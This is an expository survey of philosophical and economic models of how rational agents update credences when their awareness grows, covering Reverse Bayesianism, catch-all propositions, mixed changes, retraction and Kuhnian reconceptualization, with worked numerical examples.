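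In the second experiment, 174 participants at the University of Warwick each drew 30 marbles from each of four virtual urns, without knowing what colours to expect. After every draw, they estimated how many of the urn's 100 marbles had each colour they had seen, and how many had colours they had not yet seen. The researchers compared the ratios between the estimates for known colours just before and just after a new colour appeared. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no significant change in any of the nine comparisons. However, many participants left all their estimates unchanged, perhaps because the screen had a button for filling in the previous answers.

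These results support Reverse Bayesianism as a description of the average person, but less well as a description of individuals, since only 68 of 343 participants in the first experiment kept their ratio exactly constant. The test was also easy, because the experimenters poured the new balls on top of the old ones, so anyone paying attention could see that the proportion of 80s to 190s among the old balls had not changed. And although nobody had expected a third prize, everybody already had the concept of one. Becker and his co-authors acknowledge that a laboratory can hardly produce an event that nobody could have foreseen.

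In the published version, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (2025), Becker, Melkonyan, Proto and their colleagues report that when a regime change is possible, people eventually give up their model of the old world for a completely different one. People seem to keep the old ratios as long as they have reason to think the new situation contains the old one.

### The argument from awareness growth

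So far, we have let the agent's state space grow. De Canson points out that orthodox Bayesians cannot allow this. On her definition, they hold that rational credences are probabilities, that agents learn by conditionalization, and that the whole state space represents what is *necessary*, meaning what could not have been false. (They disagree about whether the necessity is logical or of some other type.) What is necessary does not change when somebody hears of short stories, so the space cannot grow.

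Short stories must therefore have been somewhere in the space from the start. They were not among the novels or the poetry, so there must have been a third region, "something other than a novel or poetry". Philosophers call a proposition like this a *catch-all*, which covers everything outside the possibilities the agent can specify.

Most philosophers who have discussed catch-alls think that they are a bad idea and that orthodoxy must be abandoned. De Canson calls their reasoning the argument from awareness growth and reconstructs it as follows.

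1. Orthodox Bayesianism must be able to represent lateral growth.
2. To do so, it needs catch-all propositions.
3. Any theory that needs catch-all propositions should be rejected.
4. Therefore, orthodox Bayesianism should be rejected.

Premise 3 depends on a further argument. According to that argument, a catch-all is unintelligible because the agent cannot say what it contains, there is no principled way to assign a credence to an unintelligible proposition, and a theory should not rely on propositions like that.

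The second step comes from how Bayesians weigh evidence. To update their confidence in a hypothesis, they need to know how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. A physicist in the 1890s could work this out for each of two classical theories and compare them. But "the truth is some theory that nobody has formulated" makes no particular prediction, so she could not work out how probable her observations would be if it were true.

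Among critics of orthodoxy, Steele and Stefánsson, like Bradley, limit the agent's space to the possibilities she is aware of. Wenmackers and Romeijn keep the catch-all but give it an indefinite credence or none at all.

### De Canson's refinement view

De Canson rejects all three steps of the case against catch-alls, but focuses on the second. Suppose the person who wrapped the book loves experimental literature. The recipient may then have good reason to think the book is neither a novel nor poetry, even if she cannot name any other kind of book. A physicist who knows how many successful theories have later been overturned may be confident that the correct theory is one nobody has thought of yet. In both cases the agent has evidence about the catch-all without knowing what is in it.

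She also doubts that anyone can say what makes a catch-all unintelligible. The recipient cannot list every book that is neither a novel nor poetry, but she cannot list every novel either. If somebody showed her a book that is neither, she would recognize it as such, and she could give an example by pointing to the nearest one. A person with no training in physics understands "supersymmetry" no better than "some other theory", although only the second is a catch-all.

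As for the third step, many ordinary propositions are just as hard to assign a credence to. Someone who has never discussed books with the giver may have no idea whether to expect a novel or poetry. If Bayesians had to avoid all such propositions, they would have to give up many uses of their theory.

De Canson then argues that orthodox Bayesians need catch-alls whether or not awareness ever grows. An algebra of propositions is closed under "or" and "not", so an agent who entertains "novel" and "poetry" must also entertain "neither a novel nor poetry". A book could be neither, so this catch-all is not a contradiction, and it is already in the space without anyone adding it to make room for future discoveries.

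If the agent already has a catch-all, lateral growth is a refinement. Suppose the recipient starts with 0.5 for a novel, 0.3 for poetry and 0.2 for something else. When she hears of short stories, she might divide the 0.2 into 0.15 for short stories and 0.05 for anything else. Her credences in "novel" and "poetry" stay the same, as Bradley's rule requires. De Canson concludes that all awareness growth is refinement, because it always consists in distinguishing cases that the agent used to lump together. The recipient used to lump short stories together with cookbooks and atlases, just as she might once have lumped verse with prose poems.

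### Can an agent grasp "everything else"?

Steele and Stefánsson reply that a catch-all makes sense only as what is left of a larger set after the agent removes the possibilities she can specify. For de Canson's purposes, that larger set has to contain every way the world might be. But by assumption, the agent cannot articulate some of those possibilities, so it is hard to see how she could have the whole set in mind. They add that there may not be a coherent set of all possibilities.

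Steele and Stefánsson concede that an agent can have a credence in a vague or abstract proposition without being able to spell it out, and that sensible agents often do. The tenant might well reserve some credence for "other trouble with the landlord". They call such a proposition a *subjective* catch-all. It stands for possibilities that the agent suspects she has left out, and they use it to model people who expect their awareness to grow. But they reject the *objective* catch-all, which covers absolutely everything else, and the claim that rational agents must always have one. They want their model to include people who are unaware that they are unaware of anything.

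The second urn experiment fits this distinction well. Participants gave numbers without apparent difficulty when asked about colours not yet seen. The numbers started high and fell as the draws went on, though about a third of participants still expected another colour after 30 draws. This is evidence for de Canson's claim that people can reason about a catch-all. But "some other colour" is a subjective catch-all. Participants knew that the urn held 100 marbles and had a good idea of what colours there are, so they could grasp the set they were subtracting from.

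The first experiment allowed participants to leave a catch-all out, and nearly all of them did. Their estimates for the two known prizes did not have to add up to 100%, yet 327 of 344 gave estimates that did. Of the 193 whom the experimenters had warned about new balls, only six left anything over. It would be too quick to conclude that they had no catch-all in mind, however. People with the warning wanted between 22% and 25% more for a draw from the same urn, so they may have been hoping for new prizes that they did not mention in their estimates. (Becker and his co-authors note that selling prices tend to be higher for uncertain prospects anyway.)

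Some agents may be unaware of their unawareness. De Canson argues that someone who really believes a book must be either a novel or poetry has mistaken a contingent claim for a necessary one. Under orthodox Bayesianism, this is a failure of rationality, as is failing to see the logical consequences of one's beliefs. Critics have long complained that this standard is too high for real people. De Canson accepts that this is a problem, but argues that awareness growth does not make it worse. She also thinks that such people are rare in the examples philosophers discuss. Usually the recipient of the book has not articulated any kinds besides novels and poetry, but does not believe that these are the only ones.

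In Steele and Stefánsson's model, the tenant discards as inconsistent the combination in which her flat is available at neither rent. De Canson would say that she never had grounds to discard it and that, if she keeps it, it is her catch-all. When she thinks of a sale, she then fills in a possibility she already had. By Steele and Stefánsson's criterion, "I keep renting and neither rent applies" has length one, and "I keep renting and the flat is sold" has length two. A possibility has become longer, so the change is a refinement by their own definition.

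Ordinary negation seems to favor De Canson's position. If the forecaster bets that it will not rain and the morning turns out misty, she wins, even if she had never heard of mist when she made the bet. "It will not rain" seems to have covered mist all along. In Steele and Stefánsson's model, it covered only sun and snow until she became aware of mist. They accept this, and allow a proposition to correspond to different sets of possibilities at different stages of awareness. De Canson's model better describes what she bet on, but theirs better describes her reasoning, since she gave no thought to mist when she decided how much to bet.

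As a compromise, Bradley suggested to Steele and Stefánsson that the catch-all might belong only to the person who builds the model, with the agent implicitly giving it credence 0. They object that this unnecessarily brings in an outsider's point of view. The compromise also fails because, if the catch-all has credence 0 and the agent refines it by Bradley's own rule, its parts must have credence 0 too, so short stories could never become credible.

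Romanovskiy takes a middle position. He thinks an agent may include a catch-all, provided she does not give it a definite credence or try to say how probable the evidence would be if the catch-all were true. But he finds that the existing arguments for always including one fail.

### What turns on the dispute

Refining a catch-all and expanding without one lead to the same relative credences in the possibilities that the agent can name. Take the recipient who gives 0.5 to a novel, 0.3 to poetry and 0.2 to something else. Without the catch-all, her credences in a novel and poetry would be 0.625 and 0.375, which are also in the ratio 5 to 3. After she hears of short stories, her credences with the catch-all are 0.5 for a novel, 0.3 for poetry, 0.15 for short stories and 0.05 for something else. Without the catch-all, she can reach 0.526, 0.316 and 0.158 by following Reverse Bayesianism. These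 are the same as her credences with the catch-all, conditional on the book being one of the three kinds she can name.

They differ in how much credence a new possibility can get. If the catch-all has credence 0.2, short stories can get at most 0.2 unless the recipient also acquires some evidence, whereas an expansion sets no maximum. The catch-all thus partly answers the question that Reverse Bayesianism leaves open, but it requires her to decide beforehand how much she expects to have missed. She could base this on how often she has overlooked something in the past, an approach Steele and Stefánsson credit to the economists Grant and Quiggin.

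They also differ over how a surprise affects the expectation of further surprises. If the agent only splits her catch-all, the remainder must be smaller than before. That is reasonable for someone working through a short list, but a person who has just been surprised may well expect more surprises. Both reactions occurred in the experiments. Participants who drew marbles usually lowered their estimate for unseen colours when a new one appeared. In the group with a warning and a low new prize, nobody left anything over for unknown prizes at first, but 16 of 93 did so after the second urn appeared. A defender of the refinement view has to explain the second reaction as a response to evidence, because splitting a catch-all cannot make it grow.

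In a 2023 presentation of the experiments, Becker and his colleagues also report that when a new colour appeared, participants' estimates for that colour and for those still unseen added up to more than their previous estimate for all unseen colours. Part of the increase was justified, since participants had just drawn a marble of the new colour. But the researchers think it also reflects a known bias, in which people give the parts of a possibility more credence than the whole.

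The catch-all matters for decisions when the agent can prepare for things she cannot name. A tenant who assigns probability 0.1 to "other trouble with the landlord" has a reason to keep some savings that a tenant with no catch-all lacks. But to act on that reason, she also has to estimate how bad the unnamed trouble would be, and she knows even less about that than about how likely it is.

The dispute affects how many kinds of awareness change there are. If de Canson is right that every new possibility falls under an old one, then what looks like expansion is the refinement of a catch-all. Steele and Stefánsson hold that some new possibilities fall under nothing the agent had in mind, which would make expansion a separate kind of change. In both models, the agent keeps all her old propositions when her awareness grows. Steele and Stefánsson mention that people sometimes drop possibilities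 as well, but they do not model such cases.

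## Changes that mix the two kinds or give up old possibilities

Awareness can grow by expansion and refinement at once. Steele and Stefánsson's tenant might think of a sale and of rising interest rates at the same moment, which would take her directly from four possibilities to nine. They model such a change as two successive episodes, an expansion and a refinement. This works because she could have had either thought without the other, and whichever came first would have given her six possibilities. In *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, Mahtani describes two changes that cannot be split in this way.

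### The other tenant and the other tails

A guest is staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. In the morning she hears singing from the shower, and gives credence 0.5 to "the landlord is singing" and 0.5 to "Bob is singing". As far as she knows, Bob is the only tenant, so she also gives 0.5 to "a tenant is singing". Then it occurs to her that another tenant might live in the flat.

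In the other case, someone is about to toss a fair ten pence coin. An onlooker gives a probability of 0.5 to heads and 0.5 to tails. She believes that the tails side always shows a lion, so she also gives 0.5 to "the lion will land face up". Then she becomes aware that some ten pence coins have Stonehenge on the tails side.

Suppose each of them gives the new possibility a credence of 0.2 (Mahtani leaves the number open). The guest would naturally take that 0.2 equally from the landlord and Bob, while the onlooker should take all of it from the lion.

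| The Other Tenant | Before | After | The Other Tails | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | 0.5 | 0.4 | Heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bob | 0.5 | 0.4 | Lion | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Another tenant | none | 0.2 | Stonehenge | none | 0.2 |
| Any tenant | 0.5 | 0.6 | Tails | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Whether the guest's change is a refinement or an expansion depends on how we list her old possibilities. The thought of another tenant refines the list "landlord, tenant" by splitting its second item, but expands the list "landlord, Bob" by adding a third. She had no reason to prefer either list, because "Bob" and "a tenant" described the same possibility for her. The same is true of the onlooker, who could have listed "heads, tails" or "heads, lion".

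Reverse Bayesianism, which keeps the ratios between old credences fixed, gives the wrong result in both cases. "Bob" and "a tenant" start with equal credences, so they would have to stay equal, which leaves no credence for a tenant who isn't Bob. Applying the rule only to incompatible propositions does not help. "The landlord" and "a tenant" would have to keep equal credences, so both would stay at 0.5. "The landlord" and "Bob" would also have to keep equal credences, so Bob would get 0.5 and the other tenant 0.

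Steele and Stefánsson proposed a weaker version of the rule, which fixes the ratio between the credences in two old propositions only if the new possibility has no bearing on which of them is true. This holds if the new possibility excludes both, or if they would keep their old ratio were it true. Another tenant in the shower excludes both the landlord and Bob, so those two must stay equally likely. But it would make "a tenant is singing" true, so that proposition may become more likely relative to the landlord. The rule therefore permits credences of 0.5 − k for the landlord, 0.5 − k for Bob and 2k for the other tenant, for any k from 0 to 0.5. With k = 0.1, these are the guest's credences in the table.

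For the onlooker, the same calculation gives 0.4 for heads, 0.4 for the lion and 0.2 for Stonehenge. She would then think a fair coin more likely to land tails than heads, just because she has heard of another design. Mahtani sees no formal restriction that could prevent this. The two cases have the same form and start from the same numbers, but the guest should keep the ratio of landlord to Bob, while the onlooker should keep the ratio of heads to tails.

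The coin also bears on a question that Steele and Stefánsson left open, whether a rational agent could break Awareness Rigidity in an expansion. By their criterion of length, the onlooker's change is a pure expansion, because "tails and Stonehenge" contains as many basic propositions as "tails and lion" did. Yet if she assumes that Stonehenge will not come up, her credence in heads is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, whereas the rule requires it to stay at 0.5. So a reasonable agent can break the rule in a change that counts as an expansion by their criterion.

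### Why two steps do not help

A defender of Reverse Bayesianism might try to divide the guest's change into two steps. Perhaps she first becomes aware of the other tenant and gives that possibility credence 0, which satisfies Reverse Bayesianism, and only then raises it. Mahtani answers that the second step could not be conditionalization, which never raises a credence from 0. That step would need its own rule, and that rule, rather than Reverse Bayesianism, would determine her new credences.

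Unlike the tenant, who thought of both a sale and interest rates, the guest has only one new thought, and it adds only one possibility. Her change is therefore not an expansion followed by a refinement, because one of those steps would change nothing.

She could treat the whole change as an expansion of "landlord, Bob", and Reverse Bayesianism would then keep her credences in those two equal, as it should. The onlooker could treat hers as a refinement of "heads, tails", and Bradley's rule, which keeps old credences fixed in a refinement, would leave both at 0.5. So each of them has a rule that works, but neither rule settles which one she should use.

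### Attitudes to possibilities nobody has considered

Mahtani looks for the missing information in attitudes the agent already had. Suppose the guest runs the kitchen tap, which disturbs the water in the shower, and the singer shouts to the landlord that he and Bob are tenants with rights. A guest on her first visit to what looks like communal accommodation would be mildly surprised to learn of a third occupant. An old friend who has often stayed in the same cosy flat and never heard of one would be astonished. Neither had thought of another tenant. If being unaware of a possibility meant having no attitude to it, nothing in their earlier states of mind would explain why they react so differently.

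On one version of this account, the guest had a credence in "another tenant" all along and would have bet accordingly if offered a bet. Conditionalization can then explain many changes. For example, something in the tone of the singing might both bring another tenant to mind and be evidence that a tenant is singing, so her credence in "a tenant" rises above 0.5. The onlooker might see a different coin with Stonehenge on it, which brings the design to mind but is no evidence about how this coin will land, so the onlooker's credence in tails stays at 0.5. On another version, the earlier attitude was some other kind of disposition, and the explanation is less straightforward.

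But if the possibility simply occurs to the guest, she has no new evidence to conditionalize on. Mahtani treats this as part of a wider problem for Bayesians, since people often change their credences just by thinking, even about propositions they have long had in mind.

Mahtani also does not try to extend the account to radically new concepts, which is a serious limit. The guest knows what a tenant is and has some idea of how many people share flats, so she was plausibly already disposed to bet one way or the other. It is hard to believe that the early industrialists had any such disposition towards a global greenhouse effect. The account is more convincing for familiar concepts, but there it comes close to denying that the agent was unaware of anything, as Mahtani acknowledges.

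### Deciding which proposition is which

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, draws a different lesson from Mahtani's cases. He divides awareness growth into two stages. In *awareness revision*, the agent works out which propositions she can now distinguish and which of them she had before. In *belief extension*, she gives them credences. His formal model makes explicit how an agent tells propositions apart within one state of awareness and how she matches them between two states. Reverse Bayesianism can handle cases like Mahtani's once it takes this information as input.

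The examples above show how this could work. The guest had one possibility, which she could call "Bob" or "a tenant". If she identifies it with the new proposition "Bob is singing", Reverse Bayesianism keeps Bob level with the landlord and allows credences of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If the onlooker identifies her old possibility with "tails", the rule keeps heads and tails at 0.5 each and allows the lion and Stonehenge to share the 0.5 for tails. Unlike the two steps that failed, the first stage changes no credences, so the agent never has to raise one from 0.

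Roussos leaves open how agents choose these identifications, but he proposes that they do so conservatively, preserving any reasoning about their possibilities that the discovery has not disturbed. He spells this out only for a special case. Mahtani's examples suggest what the reasoning might be. The guest thought a tenant might be singing because she thought Bob might be, so her 0.5 was originally her credence that Bob was singing. The onlooker thought the lion might come up because tails might, so her 0.5 was originally her credence in tails. A list of credences does not record which belief rested on which, and that would explain how two agents with the same numbers can have reason to change them differently.

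Steele and Stefánsson are more pessimistic. They think awareness growth replaces one possibility space with an entirely new one, in which the agent may understand any proposition differently. They conclude that there is no general way to separate the credences that a discovery affects from those it doesn't. Mahtani also warns that if every change in awareness produced a new set of propositions, Reverse Bayesianism would have nothing left to apply to. Roussos's conservatism is meant as a middle position. Its success depends on whether agents usually have good grounds for identifying an old proposition with one new proposition rather than another. The guest and the onlooker do, but their cases are simple.

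### Dietrich's theorem

Economists have also studied mixed changes through people's choices. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if she were maximizing expected utility, with definite probabilities for the states of the world and definite utilities for the outcomes. Savage kept the sets of states and outcomes fixed. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem under Changing Awareness*, lets both sets vary in fineness, meaning how many distinctions they draw, and in exhaustiveness, meaning how much they cover. A refinement changes the fineness, an expansion changes the exhaustiveness, and one change of awareness may do both.

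From six axioms, Dietrich derives expected utility at every stage of awareness, together with three rules for moving from one stage to another.

- The utilities of outcomes that the change does not affect may alter only in their scale and zero point, as when one converts Celsius to Fahrenheit.
- The probabilities of events that the change does not affect stay in proportion, much as in Reverse Bayesianism.
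- Enough probabilities never change at all. These represent objective risks.

If awareness stays fixed, the theorem reduces to Savage's.

The toss of a fair coin is a natural example of an objective risk, so the third rule could explain why the onlooker keeps heads at 0.5. The guest's credence in the landlord is not an objective risk, so it can fall, as long as it stays in proportion to her credence in Bob. But to apply the theorem correctly, one must already know that the onlooker's old states were "heads" and "tails". If one describes them as "heads" and "lion" and treats both as unaffected, the proportionality rule keeps their credences equal. With heads fixed at 0.5, lion also gets 0.5, and Stonehenge gets 0 again.

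### Giving up a possibility

Steele and Stefánsson illustrate retraction, the outright loss of an old possibility, with an example they credit to the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Someone who used to believe in homeopathy discovers that it has no effect beyond the psychological, and so no longer counts it among the alternative treatments for some condition. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that such a contraction may be rational learning and not mere forgetting, but they leave deletion and contraction for future work. Including them would complicate the model, and theories of rational belief change have mostly dealt with gaining information rather than losing it.

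In their model, awareness would contract when an agent lost one of her basic propositions. The tenant's example shows that this could have two different effects. Suppose she has nine possibilities. If she stops thinking about interest rates, three pairs of possibilities merge, which leaves six. If she instead stops thinking that the landlord might sell, three possibilities disappear, which also leaves six. A merger reverses a refinement, and each merged possibility has the combined credence of its parts. Only the disappearance is a retraction, which reverses an expansion and leaves her with credence to reassign.

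The simplest way to reassign the credence from an abandoned possibility is to keep the ratios between the remaining ones. For example, a patient wondering which treatment will help her most has credence 0.5 in a nasal spray, 0.3 in antihistamines and 0.2 in homeopathic pills. If she drops the pills and keeps the ratio between the other two, the spray gets 0.625 and the antihistamines 0.375. She would have reached the same credences by keeping the pills in mind and conditionalizing on the proposition that they are not the best treatment.

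The difference shows only later. Conditionalization sets the pills' credence to 0, and later conditionalization can't raise it. After a retraction, the pills have no credence at all. If they occur to her again, that is an expansion, and she may give them whatever credence seems right. Oddly, a possibility she has dropped from her model can return more easily than one she has considered and ruled out.

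The homeopathy example is probably not a retraction in this strict sense. The former believer has just rejected the claim that the pills work, so she presumably still understands it, and by Steele and Stefánsson's own broad definition she is still aware of the possibility. She has only shortened the list of treatments she takes seriously. The child who no longer thinks of magic as something a book could have is a clearer case, though a single question about spell books would restore the possibility.

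### The addictive painkiller

Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø give a full formal treatment of a related change, in which a discovery both adds new states and reduces the probability of an old one to 0. In their example, an injured athlete starts with a credence of 0.5 in state 2 (ready next month with the painkiller and next year without it) and 0.5 in state 4 (ready next year either way).

He then discovers that the painkiller is highly addictive. If he takes it, he will need rehabilitation, cannot compete next month, and may never compete again. Of the nine states he can now conceive of, only state 4 and one new state have positive probability. In the new state, he never competes again if he takes the painkiller and is ready next year if he does not. State 2 has become *null*, which means that what would happen in it no longer affects his choices.

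Karni and Vierø's original theorem assumed that a state with positive probability would still have positive probability after awareness grew. To drop this assumption, the three economists weaken the axiom about choice from which Reverse Bayesianism follows. Suppose the athlete prefers a bet that pays $100 in state 2 to one that pays $50 in state 4. He will reasonably reverse this preference when he learns that state 2 cannot occur. The weaker axiom therefore covers only pairs of bets with equal payoffs in every state that the discovery rules out. It implies that the ratio between two states' probabilities stays fixed if both states have positive probability before and after the discovery.

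In the athlete's case, state 4 is the only such state, so there is no ratio to preserve and he may divide his credence between it and the new state however he likes. The rule constrains him only if at least two old states survive. Suppose he had started with 0.5 for state 2, 0.1 for state 3 (ready next year with the painkiller and next month without it) and 0.4 for state 4. If he then gives 0.25 to new states, he must divide the other 0.75 in the ratio 1 to 4, giving 0.15 to state 3 and 0.6 to state 4.

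Here, unlike in Mahtani's cases, the agent can reach the same credences in two steps. The athlete might first expand his state space, giving 0.4 to state 2, 0.4 to state 4 and 0.2 to the new state. He could then conditionalize on the fact that the painkiller will not get him ready next month, which would leave 2/3 for state 4 and 1/3 for the new state. The economists point out that the timing may still affect what he does. Between the two steps, he would think the painkiller gave him a 40% chance of competing next month, so he might take it. After the second step he would have no reason to, because with it he would compete next year or never, while without it he would certainly compete next year. To find out which process people follow, the economists suggest asking for their odds immediately after the discovery and again after a delay.

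Two steps are enough because the athlete discovers two things. He discovers that his career might end, which is a new possibility, and that the painkiller will not have him ready next month, which rules out a possibility he already had in mind. This is not a retraction, because State 2 remains one of the nine states he can conceive of, even though he has ruled it out.

The same applies to the paper's main historical example, the Michelson–Morley experiment. Michelson and Morley compared the speed of light in perpendicular directions, and their failure to find a difference was strong evidence against the aether, a substance that physicists had thought filled empty space. Physicists stopped believing in the aether, but they could still describe what the experiment would have shown if the aether had existed.

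People may also disagree about what a discovery rules out. Many took genetics to refute Lamarck's hypothesis that organisms pass on characteristics they acquire during their lives, but Lysenko revived the idea in the Soviet Union in the 1930s. The economists use this example to argue that the agent's own theory of the world determines which states become null. They do not model that theory, so their theorem applies only once the agent has decided what the discovery rules out.

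### When new awareness overturns a belief

Logicians have a theory of how to give up beliefs, called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences that contains everything its members entail, and its postulates govern how a rational agent adds sentences to the set or removes them.

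An agent who removes a sentence from her beliefs can still consider it, so AGM by itself cannot represent changes of awareness. In *Awareness and AGM Belief Revision*, Schipper combines AGM with the lattice of state spaces. His model specifies which states an agent considers possible given any event. Some of his conditions correspond to the AGM postulates, and others govern awareness. For instance, an agent who learns that an event has occurred gains exactly as much awareness as one who learns only that it either has or has not occurred. Even the contradiction "You suffer from cuppacupitis and you do not" would make an agent aware of that made-up disease.

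Unlike knowledge, belief in this model can be false. An agent whose awareness grows keeps everything she knew, which Schipper describes as a qualitative version of Reverse Bayesianism, but she may give up some of her beliefs. In his example, a woman is aware of chest pain and of artery disease but of no other illness. Whenever she has chest pain, she is certain that she has artery disease, even if she does not. Then she becomes aware of cuppacupitis. There are now four states in which she has chest pain, since she might have either disease, both or neither, and she considers all four possible. She no longer believes that the pain must come from artery disease, or even that it must come from one of the two diseases.

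This result comes from a condition on how the agent revisits her old states. She collects every old state in which she would have held the beliefs she actually held. With chest pain, she would have been certain of artery disease whether or not she had it, so the collection includes "chest pain without artery disease", which she used to think impossible. She then splits each collected state according to whether she has cuppacupitis. If she had known that she had artery disease, the collection would have contained only states she already considered possible, and no state she had ruled out would have become possible again.

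The condition seems too broad. It depends on her old beliefs and on how rich her new vocabulary is, but not on whether the new concept has anything to do with those beliefs. Under this condition, hearing of a new dance would make her as unsure about the cause of her chest pain as hearing of a new disease. A better condition would bring back only the states that the new concept gave her reason to reconsider.

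Her awareness also never shrinks in this model, so she can give up a belief but not a possibility.

### Dropping the prior

If a discovery can overturn a belief, it might also overturn an agent's initial credences. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, models an agent who is slightly unsure which credences to adopt. Suppose she puts 99% weight on a prior that gives a proposition p a credence of 1/2, and 1% on another that gives p a credence of 2/3. As in a model by the economist Pietro Ortoleva, she adopts the prior with the most weight, so her credence in p is 1/2.

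She then becomes aware of a second proposition, q, which splits p into "p and q" and "p and not q", and splits not-p in the same way. Reverse Bayesianism requires the first prior to keep p at 1/2, but does not determine how q divides it, so there are many ways to extend that prior. Suppose she considers 100 of them and shares the 99% equally, giving each a weight of 0.99%. She considers only one extension of the other prior, with 3/6 for "p and q" and 1/6 for each of the other three combinations, and it keeps the full 1%. It now has the most weight of any single extension. She adopts it, and her credence in p jumps from 1/2 to 2/3. (Schipper's worked example has different figures for this extension, which would put p at 3/4, apparently by mistake. The figures here come from an earlier illustration in the same paper.)

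Every extension she considers obeys Reverse Bayesianism, and so does the way she distributes the weights, but an observer who saw only her credence in p would conclude that she had broken the rule. Schipper shows that the same can happen however small her initial doubt is. He presents the procedure as a generalization of Reverse Bayesianism that may suit experiences and ideas that transform a person's outlook.

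The jump happens only because she picks one prior instead of averaging over all of them. An agent who averaged would have a credence in p of about 0.502 both before and after thinking of q. The first prior loses the way a party might lose an election by splitting its vote among 100 candidates, and it is hard to see why that should make p more credible. A discovery may well give an agent reason to distrust her prior, but the reason would have to come from what she discovered, and q could be about anything.

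### The mapping between old and new states

All these models presuppose a way of matching old states with new ones. In Karni and Vierø's construction, the athlete's four old states automatically reappear among the nine. Steele and Stefánsson let an agent add basic propositions while keeping all the ones she has. In Schipper's models, the modeller, not the agent, specifies both the spaces and the projections from richer spaces to poorer ones, and no evidence could show that the projections were wrong. Because the projections are surjective, they also rule out retraction.

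In Mahtani's cases, the kind of change depends on the choice of mapping. If one matches "another tenant" with the guest's single old state for Bob, the change is a refinement, and her credence that the landlord is in the shower stays at 0.5. If one leaves "another tenant" unmatched, the change is an expansion, and that credence can fall. A modeller who already knows what the guest ought to believe can pick the mapping that gives this result. Roussos leaves the choice to the agent herself, who has to compare her old propositions with her current ones. The guest can do this fairly easily, because "landlord", "tenant" and "Bob" mean the same to her as they did before she thought of anyone else in the shower.

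## Reconceptualization: describing the same world in different terms

In a reconceptualization, an agent describes the same things in terms that do not correspond to her old ones. When astronomers accepted Copernicus's system, for example, they still observed the same lights in the sky, but they stopped counting the Sun as a planet and began counting the Earth as one.

No mixture of expansion, refinement and retraction can have this effect. However many possibilities an agent adds, splits or drops, each new possibility falls under at most one old one. Conversely, if each new possibility falls under at most one old one, she could have reached the new state space by dropping the old possibilities that have nothing under them, splitting those that have several new ones under them, and adding the new possibilities that fall under none. So if a new possibility falls under two or more old ones,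 the change involves more than these three operations. This can happen because several old descriptions fit the new possibility at once, or because different ones fit different cases that it covers.

The exception is a merger of old possibilities, as when the tenant stops thinking about interest rates, because it only reverses a refinement.

An agent may also redescribe something so thoroughly that none of the old possibilities fits any of the new ones. This is still a reconceptualization if the new possibilities describe the same things and replace the old ones in explaining and predicting, even though the correspondence alone would class it as retracting all the old possibilities and adding all the new ones. In the spell book example, nothing replaces the old possibilities in this way. Deciding whether two models describe the same things requires judgement, not just the correspondence.

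Reconceptualizations differ in how much of the old description an agent can recover. The following grading is the present text's own.

1. The old and new classifications cut across each other, but they have a common refinement, a finer state space from which the agent can recover both.
2. An old question no longer has a fixed answer. Either the answer depends on something that the old model left out, or every possible answer assumed something false.
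3. The old and new descriptions have no common refinement.

### Planets before and after Copernicus

The two systems of astronomy illustrate the first grade.

| | Planet for Copernicus | Not a planet for Copernicus |
|---|---|---|
| Planet for Ptolemy | Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn | Sun, Moon |
| Not a planet for Ptolemy | Earth | Sirius and the other fixed stars |

Suppose someone draws one of nine cards, each naming one of the nine bodies in the table. A follower of Ptolemy gives credence 7/9 to "it is a planet", while a follower of Copernicus gives it 6/9. Nobody could work out the second number from the first alone. But the four cells of the table have credences of 5/9, 2/9, 1/9 and 1/9, and anyone who knows these can add up the top row to get 7/9 or the left-hand column to get 6/9. The four cells are the common refinement of the two classifications. An astronomer could reach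 the new classification by splitting each of his two old possibilities in two and then merging the parts differently.

The philosophical background to this grading is the late work of Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science. Kuhn (1990), in *The Road Since Structure*, uses the planets as an example of *incommensurability*, a failure of translation between two theories. According to McDonough (2003), it was only in the last fifteen years of his career that Kuhn came to locate this failure specifically in words for kinds of things, such as "planet", "dog" or "gold". These words obey what Kuhn calls the no-overlap principle: two kinds can share members only if one is a subkind of the other. No dog is also a cat. People who come across an animal like the duck-billed platypus therefore can't just add a word to their list, but have to redesign part of the classification. (A novel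 in verse poses the same problem for a child who thinks that no book can be both a novel and poetry.)

Ptolemy's planets and Copernicus's planets overlap, but neither group contains the other, so by this principle no single language can treat both as kinds. Kuhn concludes that a follower of Ptolemy could not express the content of "planets travel around the sun" in his own terms. He compares this to the English sentence "the cat sat on the mat", which has no exact French equivalent. Depending on the mat, a French speaker would say *tapis*, *paillasson* or *carpette*, and no single French sentence is true in exactly the cases where the English one is.

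People can still learn both classifications, but Kuhn thinks this makes them bilinguals, who must always remember which language they are speaking, rather than translators. Yet a bilingual who knows whether each side would call any given heavenly body a planet can fill in the table above. He therefore has a common refinement, even if Kuhn is right that he cannot treat both sides' groups of planets as kinds, meaning groups whose members he expects to behave alike. A failure of translation in Kuhn's sense does not stop an agent from carrying over its credences and goals. Kuhn offers no formal model of such a change, though Bozdağ (2025), in *Belief Revision Based on Information States*, adapts the logic of belief revision to conceptual change in science.

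### Simultaneity

In Newton's physics, any two events happen either at the same time or one before the other. In special relativity, the order of some events depends on a *reference frame*, a system for assigning places and times from the standpoint of a particular observer. If two events are a distance Δx and a time Δt apart in one frame, then for an observer moving at speed v along the line between them, the time between them is

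Δt′ = (Δt − vΔx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²),

where c is the speed of light.

Suppose two beacons, A and B, are 300,000 km apart (about one light-second) and flash at the same time in the frame of a space station. A ship travels from A towards B at 60% of the speed of light. In the ship's frame, the time from A's flash to B's, Δt′, is (0 − 0.6)/0.8 = −0.75 seconds, so B flashes first. For a ship going the other way at the same speed, A flashes 0.75 seconds before B.

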